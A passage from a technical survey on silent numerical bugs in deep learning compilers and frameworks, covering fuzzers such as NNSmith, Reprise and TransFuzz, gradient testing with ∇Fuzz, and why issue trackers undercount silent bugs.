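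Upgrading also weakens earlier test results, because the team obtained them with different software. Repeating every test restores the evidence but can take a lot of work. Differential testing, which compares the old version's outputs with the new version's, takes less work but covers only the conditions the team tries. For example, a comparison in batches of 32 would have missed the bug in cuDNN 8.3.0.

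Maintenance releases, which add fixes to an old version without the other changes in newer versions, reduce the problem. GCC's developers released fixes for version 4.4 for almost three years, from April 2009 to March 2012. LLVM had no such releases at the time of the blog post. The post recommends supporting some compiler versions for five or even ten years, but notes that the work attracts few volunteers and that nobody had offered to pay for it.

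## What automated testing finds that users have not reported

Whether a team upgrades or keeps an old version, its software also contains bugs that nobody has reported. Researchers look for these with fuzzers. A fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but to find a silent bug it needs an oracle, a way to check whether the output is correct.

### From a random model to a bug report

*NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuzzer for compilers such as TVM, Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and NVIDIA's TensorRT. NNSmith builds a random model one operation at a time and uses a constraint solver to choose sizes that fit together. For example, an operation that rearranges a tensor into the shape 62 × 62 × 2 needs an input with exactly 7,688 numbers. The solver tends to pick the smallest size allowed, usually 1, and many bugs don't occur at that size, so NNSmith restricts the sizes to randomly chosen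 ranges.

The fuzzer then needs suitable inputs and weights. With random ones, 56.8% of NNSmith's 20-operation models produced an infinity or a NaN somewhere. Such values can hide a bug, because two infinite results look the same even if an earlier calculation was wrong. They can also cause false alarms, because correct programs may handle a NaN differently. NNSmith therefore measures how far a value lies outside an operation's safe range and adjusts the inputs to reduce that distance. For example, an input of −2 to a square root is 2 below the range, so the search moves it up towards zero. This search found usable values for 98% of the models.

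NNSmith runs each model in PyTorch and in the compiler under test. If the outputs disagree, it compiles the model again with optimizations turned off. A difference between the outputs of the optimized and unoptimized versions suggests a fault in the optimizer.

A fuzzer's tolerance also affects which bugs it can find. Reprise, the fuzzer presented in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, reports a difference only if it exceeds both 0.001 and 1%. Reprise found that torch.compile lost accuracy when computing y + exp(y), which is almost zero when y is about −0.567. Suppose the correct sum is 0.0000010 and the compiled program gets 0.0000011. This difference is 10,000 times smaller than the 0.001 threshold. But if the next operation divides 1 by the sum, the results are 1,000,000 and about 909,000, which differ by 9%. Reprise could detect the bug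 only in models where a later operation magnified the error like this. PyTorch's developers have since fixed the bug.

After a failure, the researchers reduce the test to the few operations and values that still trigger it. They also have to recognize duplicate failures. Among 10,000 programs from an older fuzzer, NeuRI, 276 crashed ONNX Runtime, but only two defects caused these crashes, and one of them caused 272. With Reprise, researchers spend about 30 minutes describing each known bug as a pattern of operations and values, which the generator then avoids. This reduced crash reports for TVM from 254 to 25.

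Duplicates are harder to recognize among wrong results because there is no error message to group them by, so the number of failing tests is a very poor estimate of the number of bugs.

### A sum that should equal 1

Reprise's softmax bug, described earlier, is a good example of how hard it can be to tell a bug from a rounding difference. In arithmetic with three decimal places, softmax turns three equal scores into three probabilities of 0.333. If a program adds them up and rounds the total down to a whole number, the results are:

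uncompiled: 0.333 + 0.333 + 0.333 = 0.999, which rounds down to 0

compiled: total replaced by 1, which rounds down to 1

In 32-bit arithmetic the shortfall is much smaller, but rounding down still turns it into a difference of 1. The bug requires at least two scores, because softmax returns exactly 1 for a single score and the compiler's shortcut is then harmless.

NNSmith had produced a very similar case with sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a large input, the reference result was slightly below 1 and the optimized result was exactly 1, so rounding them down gave 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues considered this a false alarm and filtered out cases with the same structure, whereas PyTorch's developers confirmed the softmax case as a bug.

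One possible reason for treating them differently is that torch.compile had removed the addition, whereas both sigmoid results could come from legitimate approximations. But the boundary between a bug and a legitimate approximation is not sharp, and a team that filters out every model with a rounding-down operation will also miss real bugs.

### What each comparison can miss

| Comparison | Bugs it tends to miss |
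|---|---|
| CPU against GPU | Mistakes in code that runs before the framework chooses a device |
| Compiled against uncompiled | Faulty kernels that both versions call |
| Optimized against unoptimized | Mistakes the compiler makes at every optimization level |
| Known mathematical relation | Wrong results that still satisfy the relation |

Like any differential test, the first three comparisons miss an error that both sides share. For example, a function for the mean might wrongly divide by one less than the number of entries. For 2, 4 and 9, it would return 15 / 2 = 7.5 instead of 5. If the CPU, the GPU and the compiled program all use this formula, they will all return 7.5, and these comparisons will find no difference.

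Testing a function against a mathematical relation doesn't require a second implementation, but some relations miss the bug. Doubling every entry should double the mean, and the faulty function passes that test because it returns 15 / 2 = 7.5 for 2, 4 and 9, and 30 / 2 = 15 for 4, 8 and 18. It fails the test that the mean of identical entries should equal that entry, since it returns 9 / 2 = 4.5 for three 3s.

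*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TransFuzz, which takes its test oracles from old bug reports. A language model extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and the oracle, which is the check that exposed it. TransFuzz then looks for functions that do similar things and writes a matching test for each. It generated 35,909 test programs from 7,466 past PyTorch issues, for about $89 in model fees.

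A check that is valid for one function may be wrong for another. In one old report, compiled multiplication gave different answers for a × b and b × a. TransFuzz applied the same test to the remainder function, where order should matter, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 but 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. A language model caught this mistake when it reviewed the evidence in a second stage. The final false alarm rate was still 28.58%.

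Fuzzing can also fail because the test program has no single right answer. *DESIL* (Suo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, including deep learning compilers. One generated program tried to read six numbers from a 14-number array, starting at position 9. Positions are counted from zero, so only five numbers remain, and MLIR does not define the sixth value. Two correctly compiled versions of this program can therefore return different values.

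DESIL rewrites such programs before it compares differently optimized versions. In this case, it adds a check that substitutes a larger array if the original is too short. Suo and colleagues extended two earlier fuzzers to compare results in the same way, but without these repairs, and about 97% of the silent bugs those fuzzers reported were false alarms.

### The new bugs

| Fuzzing study | Software tested | New bugs | Silent bugs | Confirmed or fixed, all kinds | Confirmed or fixed, silent |
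|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (NNSmith) | TVM, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, PyTorch's model exporter | 72 | 17 | 58 | Not given |
| Suo and colleagues (DESIL) | MLIR | 42 | 23 | 33 | 17 |
| Zhang and colleagues (TransFuzz) | PyTorch, TensorFlow, MindSpore | 79 | 31 | Not given | Not given |
| Li and colleagues (AlignGuard) | torch.compile | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Reprise | TVM, PyTorch, ONNX Runtime | 25 | 10 | 19 | 7 |
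| Yuan and colleagues | TorchDynamo | 23 | At least 2 | 15 | At least 2 |

The number of confirmed bugs for *DESIL* comes from its October 2025 conference abstract. Six months earlier, developers had confirmed or fixed only 12 of the 23 silent bugs it found, so the other recent figures may rise too.

At most 23 of the 79 bugs TransFuzz found produce wrong results. Another 48 are crashes, and the 31 silent bugs, all in PyTorch, include seven wrong messages and one slowdown. Zhang and colleagues classify only four bugs as "wrong outputs". Two of these are in functions that return yes or no, such as whether a device supports bfloat16, and the other two are in the addition functions add and addcmul.

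The total also depends on what counts as a separate bug. At least five of TransFuzz's silent bugs are in closely related functions that set the state of the random number generator. Zhang and colleagues transferred all five from the same old issue and reported them together, so they may well share a cause. Liu and colleagues counted independent fixes where they could, which avoids counting one mistake several times.

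Even so, TransFuzz's silent bugs are good evidence of what simpler oracles miss. Comparing CPU and GPU outputs would have exposed only one of the 31, and 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

All ten silent bugs that Reprise found are miscompilations, six in PyTorch and four in ONNX Runtime. Developers fixed two, confirmed five, declined to fix one, and had not yet responded to the other two. The eight bugs Reprise found in TVM were all crashes.

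AlignGuard, the testing tool that Li and colleagues built after studying 116 torch.compile bugs, has the highest confirmation rate. It uses a language model to turn each old bug into rules for changing a test. One rule adds an in-place operation wherever a test contains a view of another tensor. AlignGuard applied its rules to 341 of PyTorch's compiler tests, none of which had revealed a wrong result before the changes.

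Of the 23 bugs it found, 12 involved memory, seven involved operators, three involved graph capture and one involved precision. In one of the operator bugs, a program added 1 to the complex number 1 + 0i, and the compiled version returned 2 + 1i instead of 2 + 0i. PyTorch's developers have fixed ten of the 23 bugs.

Yuan and colleagues also started from known causes. They had GPT-5 write ten tests for each of 17 kinds of TorchDynamo bug and ran the 170 tests with and without compilation. They found 23 new bugs; PyTorch's developers confirmed 15 and resolved ten. Only two carry the developers' label for silent errors.

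Seven of the new bugs occurred because TorchDynamo ignored a method that the user had redefined, the same kind of mistake as the reported bug with unequal objects. Developers had fixed that case but left similar ones. Three other bugs shared a root cause, and a fix for one left the other two in place. So a closed report doesn't mean developers have removed the underlying weakness.

### Known bugs that the fuzzers missed

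Li and colleagues tested how well five fuzzers detect known silent bugs. They selected 77 of their 116 torch.compile bugs, each with an identifiable fix and reproducible in a public release on an ordinary CPU or GPU. They ran the fuzzers on PyTorch versions 2.0 to 2.7. They counted a bug as detected if one of a fuzzer's tests failed just before the developers' fix and passed just after it.

Together, the five fuzzers detected 26 of the 77 bugs, or 33.8%. NeuRI and WhiteFox detected 12 each, DeepConstr six, and Opera and NNSmith four each, with some overlap.

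| Type of bug | Bugs in the benchmark | Detected by at least one fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 33 | 17 |
| Memory | 22 | 6 |
| Graph | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

The fuzzers missed all 15 graph bugs for three reasons. Six bugs involved ordinary Python features or utility functions that do no arithmetic, which the fuzzers rarely include in their models. Five appeared only after a change to the surrounding settings, such as a mode that replaces one operation with another. The other four needed a special test procedure to expose them. For example, a bug that appears when the program reuses a cached graph may require several calls, but most fuzzers compile and run each model once.

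A fuzzer can test an operation and still miss a bug in it. For each of 13 missed bugs that involved a single operation, at least one fuzzer had run that operation, but without the extreme values or unusual settings that trigger the fault. The fuzzers also ran nearly all the in-place operations involved in the missed memory bugs, but not on the complicated views where those operations fail.

The 33.8% may be too high an estimate of the share of user-discovered bugs that fuzzers can detect. Li and colleagues did not exclude issues filed by fuzzing teams, and for WhiteFox they used the test cases that its developers had published. Some of the 77 bugs could therefore have been originally found with the same tools. But they ran the fuzzers with default settings, and longer or better-targeted runs might find more.

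The benchmark does not include AlignGuard. Testing it on the same 77 bugs would be unfair, because it derives its rules from the collection that contains them.

### AI agents that search the code

Most of the recent fuzzers use language models to write tests. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead presents PHOENIX, a tool whose AI agents look for bugs by reading PyTorch's source code without running it. PHOENIX starts from 40 past bug fixes and 16 general security weaknesses. One agent summarizes each type of mistake, and another finds code where it could recur. A third describes how a tensor's shape, data type, memory layout and other properties pass between Python, C++ and GPU code. The last agent checks whether every layer's assumptions hold.

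For example, PyTorch's EmbeddingBag looks up and combines groups of vectors. Its Python interface required inputs with particular numbers of dimensions, but the C++ code did not enforce this and could continue with an invalid input. Someone reading only one of the two could easily miss the mismatch.

PHOENIX found 31 new bugs, and PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 and merged 20 patches. The fuzzers that Yang and colleagues used for comparison missed 30 of the 31. The bugs may include crashes and unsafe memory access as well as wrong results, because PHOENIX searches for all three. Because PHOENIX reads code, it needs neither the affected hardware nor an input that triggers the fault. But this method is probably less suited to finding a formula that becomes inaccurate only for certain values. Google's AI agents, which tested XLA for TPUs, searched more directly for silent errors.

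### Whether these bugs affect real models

A common objection to fuzzing is that it finds corner cases that no real program would encounter, and some examples support this. Few people have a reason to add up softmax probabilities and round the total down. One of Reprise's ONNX Runtime bugs turned the absolute value of zero into negative zero, which compares as equal to zero and matters only if a later operation depends on the sign. Each of Reprise's ten silent bugs appeared in only one pattern, whereas one TVM crash appeared in 11. The true number of patterns could be higher, but these silent bugs seem to have narrow triggers.

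Bugs with unusual triggers can still matter, though. Many of the torch.compile bugs that users reported also depended on unusual parameters or extreme values, and the wrong results in cuBLAS usually required a rare combination of conditions.

Maintainers' reactions are the best available evidence against the objection that such bugs are artificial. PyTorch's developers labeled 14 of AlignGuard's 23 bugs (61%) high priority, compared with a rough estimate, given earlier, of 45% for all reports of wrong output from torch.compile. This result may not apply to fuzzers that build random models, because AlignGuard starts with PyTorch's own tests and imitates bugs that have already occurred.

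A priority label is also only a first judgment. Zhang and colleagues reported that compiling an attention function changed its gradients, and PyTorch's developers marked the report as high priority. After several rounds of discussion, the developers decided that the difference was acceptable rounding. And a label may reflect how serious a wrong result would be, even if it rarely occurs.

There is some direct evidence that bugs found by fuzzers also affect users, but it concerns crashes. A month after Liu and colleagues reported that TVM could not import certain matrix multiplications, users ran into the same problem and asked for a fix. NNSmith also drew attention to a series of mismatches between 32-bit and 64-bit integers in TVM, one of which had stopped models from working in production. None of the fuzzing studies documents a silent bug that a fuzzer found before it affected a real model.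 Li and colleagues cite OLMo as an example of the harm a torch.compile bug can do, but a bug report, not a fuzzer, revealed that problem.

The lack of such cases is weak evidence that the bugs are harmless, because people may not notice a wrong result or trace it to the compiler. The age of TransFuzz's bugs is equally ambiguous, since a silent bug that goes unreported for more than three years has either been triggered by hardly anyone or not been recognized by those who triggered it. Researchers could get a better answer by searching public models for the combinations of operations that trigger known bugs. Reprise already stores the bugs it finds in a form that a program can match against a model's graph, but so far it has used them only to avoid generating the same failures.

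## Tests of automatic differentiation and gradients

Most fuzzers for deep learning compilers compare a model's outputs and ignore its gradients, even though the gradients come from separate code.

### A wrong derivative rule in a small model

Suppose a model predicts a number y from an input x, using a weight w and a bias c. With a target t and a squared-error loss, the calculation has three operations:

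1. p = w × x
2. y = p + c
3. loss = (y − t)²

If w and c both start at 0, an example with x = 3 and t = 9 gives y = 0 and a loss of 81. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the kind that frameworks use for training, then works backward from the loss:

1. The gradient for y is 2 × (y − t) = −18.
2. The addition passes this value on unchanged, so p and c also have gradients of −18.
3. The multiplication rule multiplies the gradient for p by x, so w has a gradient of −18 × 3 = −54.

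Now suppose the multiplication rule leaves out the factor x and gives w a gradient of −18. The forward pass doesn't use this rule, so the model still computes the right prediction and loss for any weights. A test with x = 1 would miss the bug even if it checked the gradient, because leaving out a factor of 1 doesn't change the result.

With a second example, x = 1 and t = 3, the average gradients for w and c are −30 and −12 under the correct rule, but −12 and −12 under the faulty one. Training on both examples with a learning rate of 0.1 gives:

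| | Correct rule: w, c | Correct rule: loss | Faulty rule: w, c | Faulty rule: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 45 | 0, 0 | 45 |
| After 1 step | 3, 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.2, 1.2 | 9 |
| After 100 steps | 2.99, 0.03 | 0.0002 | 2, 2 | 1 |

For a small step, the loss changes by about

−learning rate × (correct gradient · faulty gradient)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Here the sum is (−30) × (−12) + (−12) × (−12) = 504. The loss falls as long as this sum is positive, even though the step goes in the wrong direction.

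The faulty run stops at w = 2 and c = 2, where the model predicts 4 and 8 instead of 3 and 9. The errors of 1 and −1 cancel in the faulty gradient, but the correct gradient for w is still −2. An engineer who saw the loss fall from 45 to 1 and level off might reasonably try a different learning rate. A smaller one would reach the same plateau more slowly.

According to Cano and colleagues, silent miscompilations on TPUs look like unstable training or a decline in model quality, and some only slow convergence or disturb the loss late in a run. One pass through XLA's test suite involves more than a million test executions, but it is impractical for Google to include long training runs.

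### Checking a gradient numerically

A simple way to check a derivative is to change the input slightly in both directions and measure the slope:

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

For f(x) = x³ at x = 2, the derivative is 3 × 2² = 12. With h = 0.001, the formula gives

(8.012006001 − 7.988005999) / 0.002 = 12.000001

The error for this function is exactly h², so a smaller h should give a better answer. On a computer it eventually gives a worse one. The last column below shows what happens if the computer rounds only the two cubes, to 32-bit precision:

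| h | Exact arithmetic | With 32-bit cubes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.01 | 12.01 |
| 0.001 | 12.000001 | 11.9998 |
| 0.000001 | 12.000000 | 12.16 |
| 0.00000001 | 12.000000 | 0 |

Just above 8, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001 apart, so in the last row both cubes round to 8. Dividing by 2h magnifies the rounding error. Developers therefore prefer to run this check in 64-bit precision, where the rounding error at h = 0.001 is around a trillionth. A 64-bit check cannot reveal a bug that occurs only in a 16-bit kernel, which needs a different test.

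The formula also fails near a kink. ReLU, a common function in neural networks, returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. At x = 0.0004 its slope is 1, but with h = 0.001 the formula gives (0.0014 − 0) / 0.002 = 0.7. A tester comparing the two values would report a bug in correct code.

The check is also slow because it needs two forward passes for every weight. Checking a single gradient of a model with a billion weights would take two billion forward passes, so the check is practical only for small tests.

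### ∇Fuzz

Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, automated such checks with a tool called ∇Fuzz. They tested PyTorch 1.11, TensorFlow 2.9, JAX 0.3.14 and OneFlow 0.7.0, generating 1,000 inputs for each library function by altering inputs from existing code. For each input, ∇Fuzz works as follows:

1. It runs the function ten times and stops if the outputs vary.
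2. It runs the function with reverse-mode and forward-mode differentiation and checks that the output is still the same.
3. It compares the gradients from the two modes with each other and with a numerical estimate.
4. If everything agrees, it treats the gradient as a new function and repeats the test, which checks second derivatives.

Forward mode calculates derivatives alongside the values, starting from one input. In the model above, p changes three times as fast as w because x = 3, and y changes at the same rate as p. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is therefore −18 × 3 = −54, as in reverse mode. Forward mode needs a separate pass for each weight, which makes it too slow for ordinary training, but it is useful as a test because it often relies on different code from reverse mode.

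Comparing forward mode with reverse mode can reveal bugs like one in PyTorch's trace function, which adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A matrix with four rows and two columns has two diagonal entries, so two entries of the gradient should be 1. Forward mode returned a gradient with two 1s, but reverse mode returned one with three.

Both modes can also give the same wrong answer. PyTorch's hardshrink function replaces small values with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold of 0, it returns its input, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Both modes returned a slope of 0 for an input of 0, and only the numerical estimate was correct.

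In some cases, turning on differentiation changed a function's output. One JAX function, given the index −7 for a row of the numbers 1 to 5, normally returned the first number, 1, but returned 4 in reverse mode. In that mode, JAX adjusted the negative index more than once. Two adjustments would explain the 4, since −7 + 5 = −2 and −2 + 5 = 3, which is the position of the number 4 when counting from zero.

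| Library | Functions tested | Bugs found | Confirmed | Confirmed, in automatic differentiation | Confirmed, found through gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1,071 | 80 | 77 | 64 | 46 |
| TensorFlow | 1,902 | 29 | 23 | 18 | 19 |
| JAX | 634 | 34 | 23 | 20 | 9 |
| OneFlow | 299 | 30 | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 3,906 | 173 | 144 | 107 | 79 |

Of the 144 confirmed bugs, 117 were new to the developers, who had fixed 38 by the time of the paper. Of the 107 bugs in automatic differentiation, 46 occurred only in reverse mode, 14 only in forward mode and 47 in both. Another 33 appeared in ordinary function calls, and the other four were in the libraries' own tools for checking gradients numerically.

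At least 28 of the 107 bugs must have appeared through outputs rather than gradients, because only 79 confirmed bugs of any kind appeared through gradients. Some of the 107 were crashes. PyTorch's KLDivLoss, for example, crashed during differentiation when its input had the shape 5 × 5 × 5 and its target had five entries. Yang and colleagues do not count crashes separately, so the paper gives no exact number of silent gradient bugs.

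∇Fuzz found eight of the 79 bugs by checking second derivatives. For example, JAX's power function, a to the power b, passed the first-derivative test at a = 2 and b = 0. Differentiating with respect to a and b should then give 0.5 in either order, but reverse mode gave 0.5 in one order and 2 in the other. Eight is probably an underestimate, since ∇Fuzz does not test second derivatives once a first-derivative test fails.

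Nested derivatives can also fail through what the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) calls perturbation confusion. Suppose a program differentiates x + y with respect to y, multiplies the result by x, and differentiates the product with respect to x. The inner derivative is 1, so the final answer should also be 1. If the software mixes up the two differentiations, it treats x and y as changing together, and both the inner derivative and the final answer become 2.

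### False alarms and priority labels

Without filters, two-thirds of the gradient mismatches that ∇Fuzz reported were false alarms. One filter checks for kinks by testing five random points within 0.0001 of the input. If the output or the numerical gradient differs at any of them, ∇Fuzz discards the case. The hardshrink bug passes this filter because hardshrink is a straight line when its threshold is 0.

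The other filter discards every case in which the input and output have different precisions, because rounding can make the numerical slope wrong. For example, if a function converts 16.0 from 64 bits to 16 bits, adding 0.0001 to the input does not change the output, so the numerical slope is 0 instead of 1. This filter also prevents ∇Fuzz from finding gradient bugs that occur only when a function changes precision. Such changes are common in large training runs.

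Together, the filters reduced the false alarm rate for gradients to 22.4%. The researchers found no real bugs among the discarded cases, but widening the first filter's search for kinks from a distance of 0.0001 to 0.001 would have discarded two real PyTorch bugs.

Developers rejected six reports, three of which involved low-precision numbers. In one of these, JAX calculated the derivative of sin(πx)/(πx) at −0.125 in bfloat16. The exact value is about 0.405, but reverse mode gave 0.344, an error of about 15%, and forward mode gave 0.375. The developers considered this loss of accuracy "a worthwhile tradeoff for speed in deep learning contexts".

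Developers took other reports very seriously. PyTorch had 78 high-priority bugs in May and June 2022. Eleven of them involved automatic differentiation, and ∇Fuzz had found six of those 11. In one of the six, reverse mode returned a gradient of 0 for rrelu, a variant of ReLU, at positive inputs, where the slope should be 1. The power function bug was the only automatic differentiation bug that JAX's developers had ever labelled urgent. Adding it to the PyTorch counts gives the paper's figure of seven out of 12 high-priority differentiation bugs in two months. The share is high partly because the researchers were filing their reports during those months, but the labels are good evidence that the bugs mattered to maintainers.

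### Points without a derivative

The absolute value function has a slope of −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so it has no derivative at 0. JAX returns 1 there, while the central difference formula gives (|h| − |−h|) / 2h = 0. This disagreement is not a bug, because no answer is correct at that point.

A harder case is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every input and so has a slope of 1 everywhere. Frameworks commonly use 0 as the slope of ReLU at 0. That choice is acceptable on its own, but at x = 0 the chain rule then adds 0 from each term and gives the whole expression a slope of 0 instead of the correct 1.

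*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) proves that automatic differentiation gives the standard derivative for almost all inputs, for a class containing nearly all functions in deep learning. This theorem is a more careful version of an informal argument that people often use to dismiss non-differentiable points. They argue that these points form a measure-zero set, which means that a randomly chosen real number has zero probability of being one of them. The paper gives counterexamples to the informal argument.

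That theorem still allows wrong answers at isolated points, and the numbers a computer can store are isolated points. Exact zeros are also common, for instance in padding and after a ReLU. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) therefore studies networks whose weights are numbers of this kind. If the layers have biases, automatic differentiation gives the true derivative wherever the network has one.

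Biases help because they can move the kinks separately. In ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(−x + c), the kinks cancel at x = 0 only if b and c stay at 0. If b and c are also trainable, the network has no derivative at that point, so there is no correct value that the framework could fail to return.

The theory helps to sort bug reports, but it doesn't settle every case. PyTorch's developers confirmed the hardshrink report, although the gradient was wrong at only one input, which the theorem about almost all inputs would permit. A sensible first check is whether the complete function has a derivative at the input. If it does, a gradient that differs from that derivative is at least inaccurate, and developers can decide whether to fix it.

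Comparing frameworks won't always reveal problems with automatic differentiation. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (2023) explains that some confusing results come from its common methods and so appear in several tools.

### Hand-written backward kernels

A framework can derive the gradient of a program made of known operations, but it can't differentiate the code inside a custom GPU kernel, so the kernel's author usually writes a second kernel for the backward pass. The two kernels can be inconsistent, as in the FlashAttention bug where only the forward pass skipped the blocks the user had excluded.

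*Streaming Structured Inference with Flash-SemiCRF* (2026) describes numerical checks of such kernels for a model that divides long sequences into labelled segments. With h = 0.001, the numerical and hand-written gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 and a normalized maximum error below 0.00005. Cosine similarity measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction. It is 0.92 for the faulty rule in the small model above, but it would be exactly 1 if every entry were double its correct value, so the check also needs the normalized maximum error.

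These numerical gradients come only from the forward kernel. If that kernel computes the wrong function, the backward kernel can match the numerical gradients and still be wrong. The paper partly guards against this by checking known properties of the results, such as whether the probabilities at each position add up to 1.

Comparison with a separate high-precision reference can reveal errors in both the forward and backward passes. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested their own backward kernel for a family of language model layers this way, and it matched the reference to within 0.0033. They also built a set of 12 tests, including a gradient check, and applied it to 2,638 kernels that language models had written and another system had accepted. Of these, 39.5% failed a test that needs no tolerance, mostly because they replaced a NaN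 or an infinity with an ordinary number. The collection contained only forward kernels, so the gradient check could not run and the 39.5% does not apply to gradients.

### Gradients in compiled models

∇Fuzz predates torch.compile, which introduced new kinds of gradient bugs. Li and colleagues list missing support for autograd.Function, the PyTorch class that lets users write their own backward rules, among the causes of graph capture bugs. A compiled model can also return the right output but no gradients, as happened when a user turned gradients on after compilation.

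Ge and colleagues built RONDO, a tool that checks outputs, gradients and stored values such as the random number generator's state. It compares the uncompiled model with two compiled versions, one that keeps information from earlier calls and one that starts afresh each time. RONDO found 117 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore, 35 of which depended on earlier calls. The other 82 include incorrect gradients, crashes and missing input checks. In one case, PyTorch's weight normalization produced wrong outputs as well as infinite or NaN gradients.

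The testing tool in *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* led to 12 reports of numerical errors in PyTorch, all in compiled programs. Five involved NaN or infinite values, and the other seven involved incorrect gradients, integer overflows or skipped input checks. All 31 crashes the tool found were in MindSpore.

Errors in the backward pass can be visible to the user. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (2025) reports a case in which SliceGrad, a kernel that calculates gradients for slices of a tensor, failed to run and the framework logged an error. The paper also reports bugs in loss and gradient calculations but, like the other recent studies, does not separately count silently wrong gradients.

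## Why issue trackers undercount silent numerical bugs

Most of the confirmed bugs that ∇Fuzz found were new to the developers, although the affected functions were already in public releases. To reach a published count, a bug usually has to go through these steps:

1. A user runs the faulty code with an input that triggers the bug.
2. The user notices that something is wrong.
3. The user suspects the tool and not their own program.
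4. The user files a report.
5. A developer reproduces the problem.
6. A developer confirms that it is a bug.
7. Somebody fixes it and records which change fixed it.
8. Researchers find the report or the fix and keep it in their sample.

Some bugs skip the first four steps because a developer finds them while working on the code. A study of merged fixes therefore depends less on users than a study of bug reports does. Crashes can also be missed at some step, so the published share of silent bugs is too low only if silent bugs are missed more often than crashes.

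### Noticing a wrong result

There is no clear evidence that users trigger silent bugs less often than crashes, but silent bugs are harder to notice. A crash stops the program, while a wrong result is visible only to someone who knows roughly what the result should be. One respondent to Tambon and colleagues' survey had found wrong parameter settings mostly by comparing losses across models and combinations of parameters. Another reported that TensorFlow, running on a GPU, returned vectors of zeros without a warning when given a negative position to look up in a table of vectors.

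Tambon and colleagues also compared how the survey and the tracker rank seven kinds of silent bug by frequency. They report a rank correlation of −0.24, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Their published percentages give about −0.14, but with only seven items to rank, neither figure differs clearly from zero. The survey therefore does not support the tracker's proportions.

A user who notices a wrong result will often look for the mistake in their own code first. This is usually sensible, since Hong and colleagues found hundreds of user programs with the same symptoms. But Simon spent days changing settings before looking inside PyTorch, and a user who happens to find a setting that works may never report the bug.

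### Reproducing and confirming a report

Chen and colleagues report that 154 of the 243 incorrect-functionality bugs they studied appeared during training. Such a bug may take hours or days to appear. Developers then have to repeat the training to check a fix, and randomness makes the runs harder to compare. A similar share of crashes (350 of 514) occurred in training, but a crash leaves an error message to start from.

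Long and Chen (2022), in *On Reporting Performance and Accuracy Bugs for Deep Learning Frameworks*, examined what happens to reports without an obvious failure. From 22,522 issues filed in ten frameworks between 2014 and 2019, they drew at random until they had 664 about speed, memory use, hangs or accuracy, excluding crashes. In eight of the ten frameworks, the median time to establish whether a report revealed a bug was a week or more. In several, a quarter of the reports took over 100 days.

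| Framework | Fixed | Resolved without a code change | Closed without a conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 12% | 29% | 25% | 18% |
| Keras | 4% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| PyTorch | 20% | 19% | 7% | 34% |
| MXNet | 20% | 32% | 19% | 20% |

The third group combines reports that lapsed through inactivity with those closed without a stated reason. The remaining reports include duplicates and reports of behaviour the developers intended.

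Long and Chen found that between 69% and 100% of closed reports, depending on the framework, were unrelated to a bug or impossible to classify. Some of these reports may still describe real faults, because Long and Chen counted a report as unrelated if the user had accepted a workaround, and a workaround can leave the fault in place.

At most 6% of reports in any framework were closed as impossible to reproduce, but this figure may understate how often reproduction is an obstacle. Users who couldn't build a small example may never have filed a report, and some of the stale reports may be ones nobody could reproduce.

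The torch.compile study gives the clearest figures on confirmation. Of 253 reports of wrong output, 34 were known duplicates. Developers confirmed 126 of the remaining 219. Li and colleagues dropped the other 93 (37% of the 253) because developers had not confirmed them. Developers had called some of these expected behaviour and closed others without a fix. If there are no further duplicates, the 219 reports represent between 126 and 219 separate bugs.

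Li and colleagues may also have excluded some reports of wrong results earlier, because their first filter treated a lack of developer confirmation as a sign that an issue was not a bug. They removed crash reports before checking the rest for confirmation, so there is no crash figure to compare with the 37%. The 37% is a real loss of reports, but it doesn't prove that reports of silent bugs are lost at a higher rate than crash reports at this step.

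### Fixes without a link to the report

In Long and Chen's sample, about half of the reports that revealed a bug had no patch of their own. Somebody commented that the problem had gone away in a newer release, presumably because of another change. Similarly, in their study of Keras, Tambon and colleagues could identify the fixing change for only 29 of their 77 silent bugs. They suspect that developers fixed most of the others alongside a bug that was not silent.

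Many studies, including the one of TorchDynamo, accept only bugs with a recorded fix. A similar rule would have removed more than half of the Keras sample. Yuan and colleagues attribute the large number of crashes in their TorchDynamo sample partly to explicit failures being easier to detect and report.

Researchers have studied missing links between bug reports and fixes in ordinary software for much longer. *The Missing Links* (Bachmann, Bird and colleagues, 2010) points out that developers do not always record which changes fix bugs, so the linked bugs can be a biased sample of all fixed bugs. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird, Bachmann and colleagues) found systematic bias in data from five open-source projects. More severe bugs were less likely to have a link, and the likelihood of a link also varied with the experience of the developer who made the fix.

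Researchers have also studied issues that are labeled as bugs but describe something else, such as a feature request. *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (2013) concludes from earlier work that this mislabeling has a weaker effect than missing links between bug reports and code changes. These results come from projects whose developers typed bug numbers into change descriptions by hand. GitHub makes linking easier, so the bias may differ in size in PyTorch or TensorFlow.

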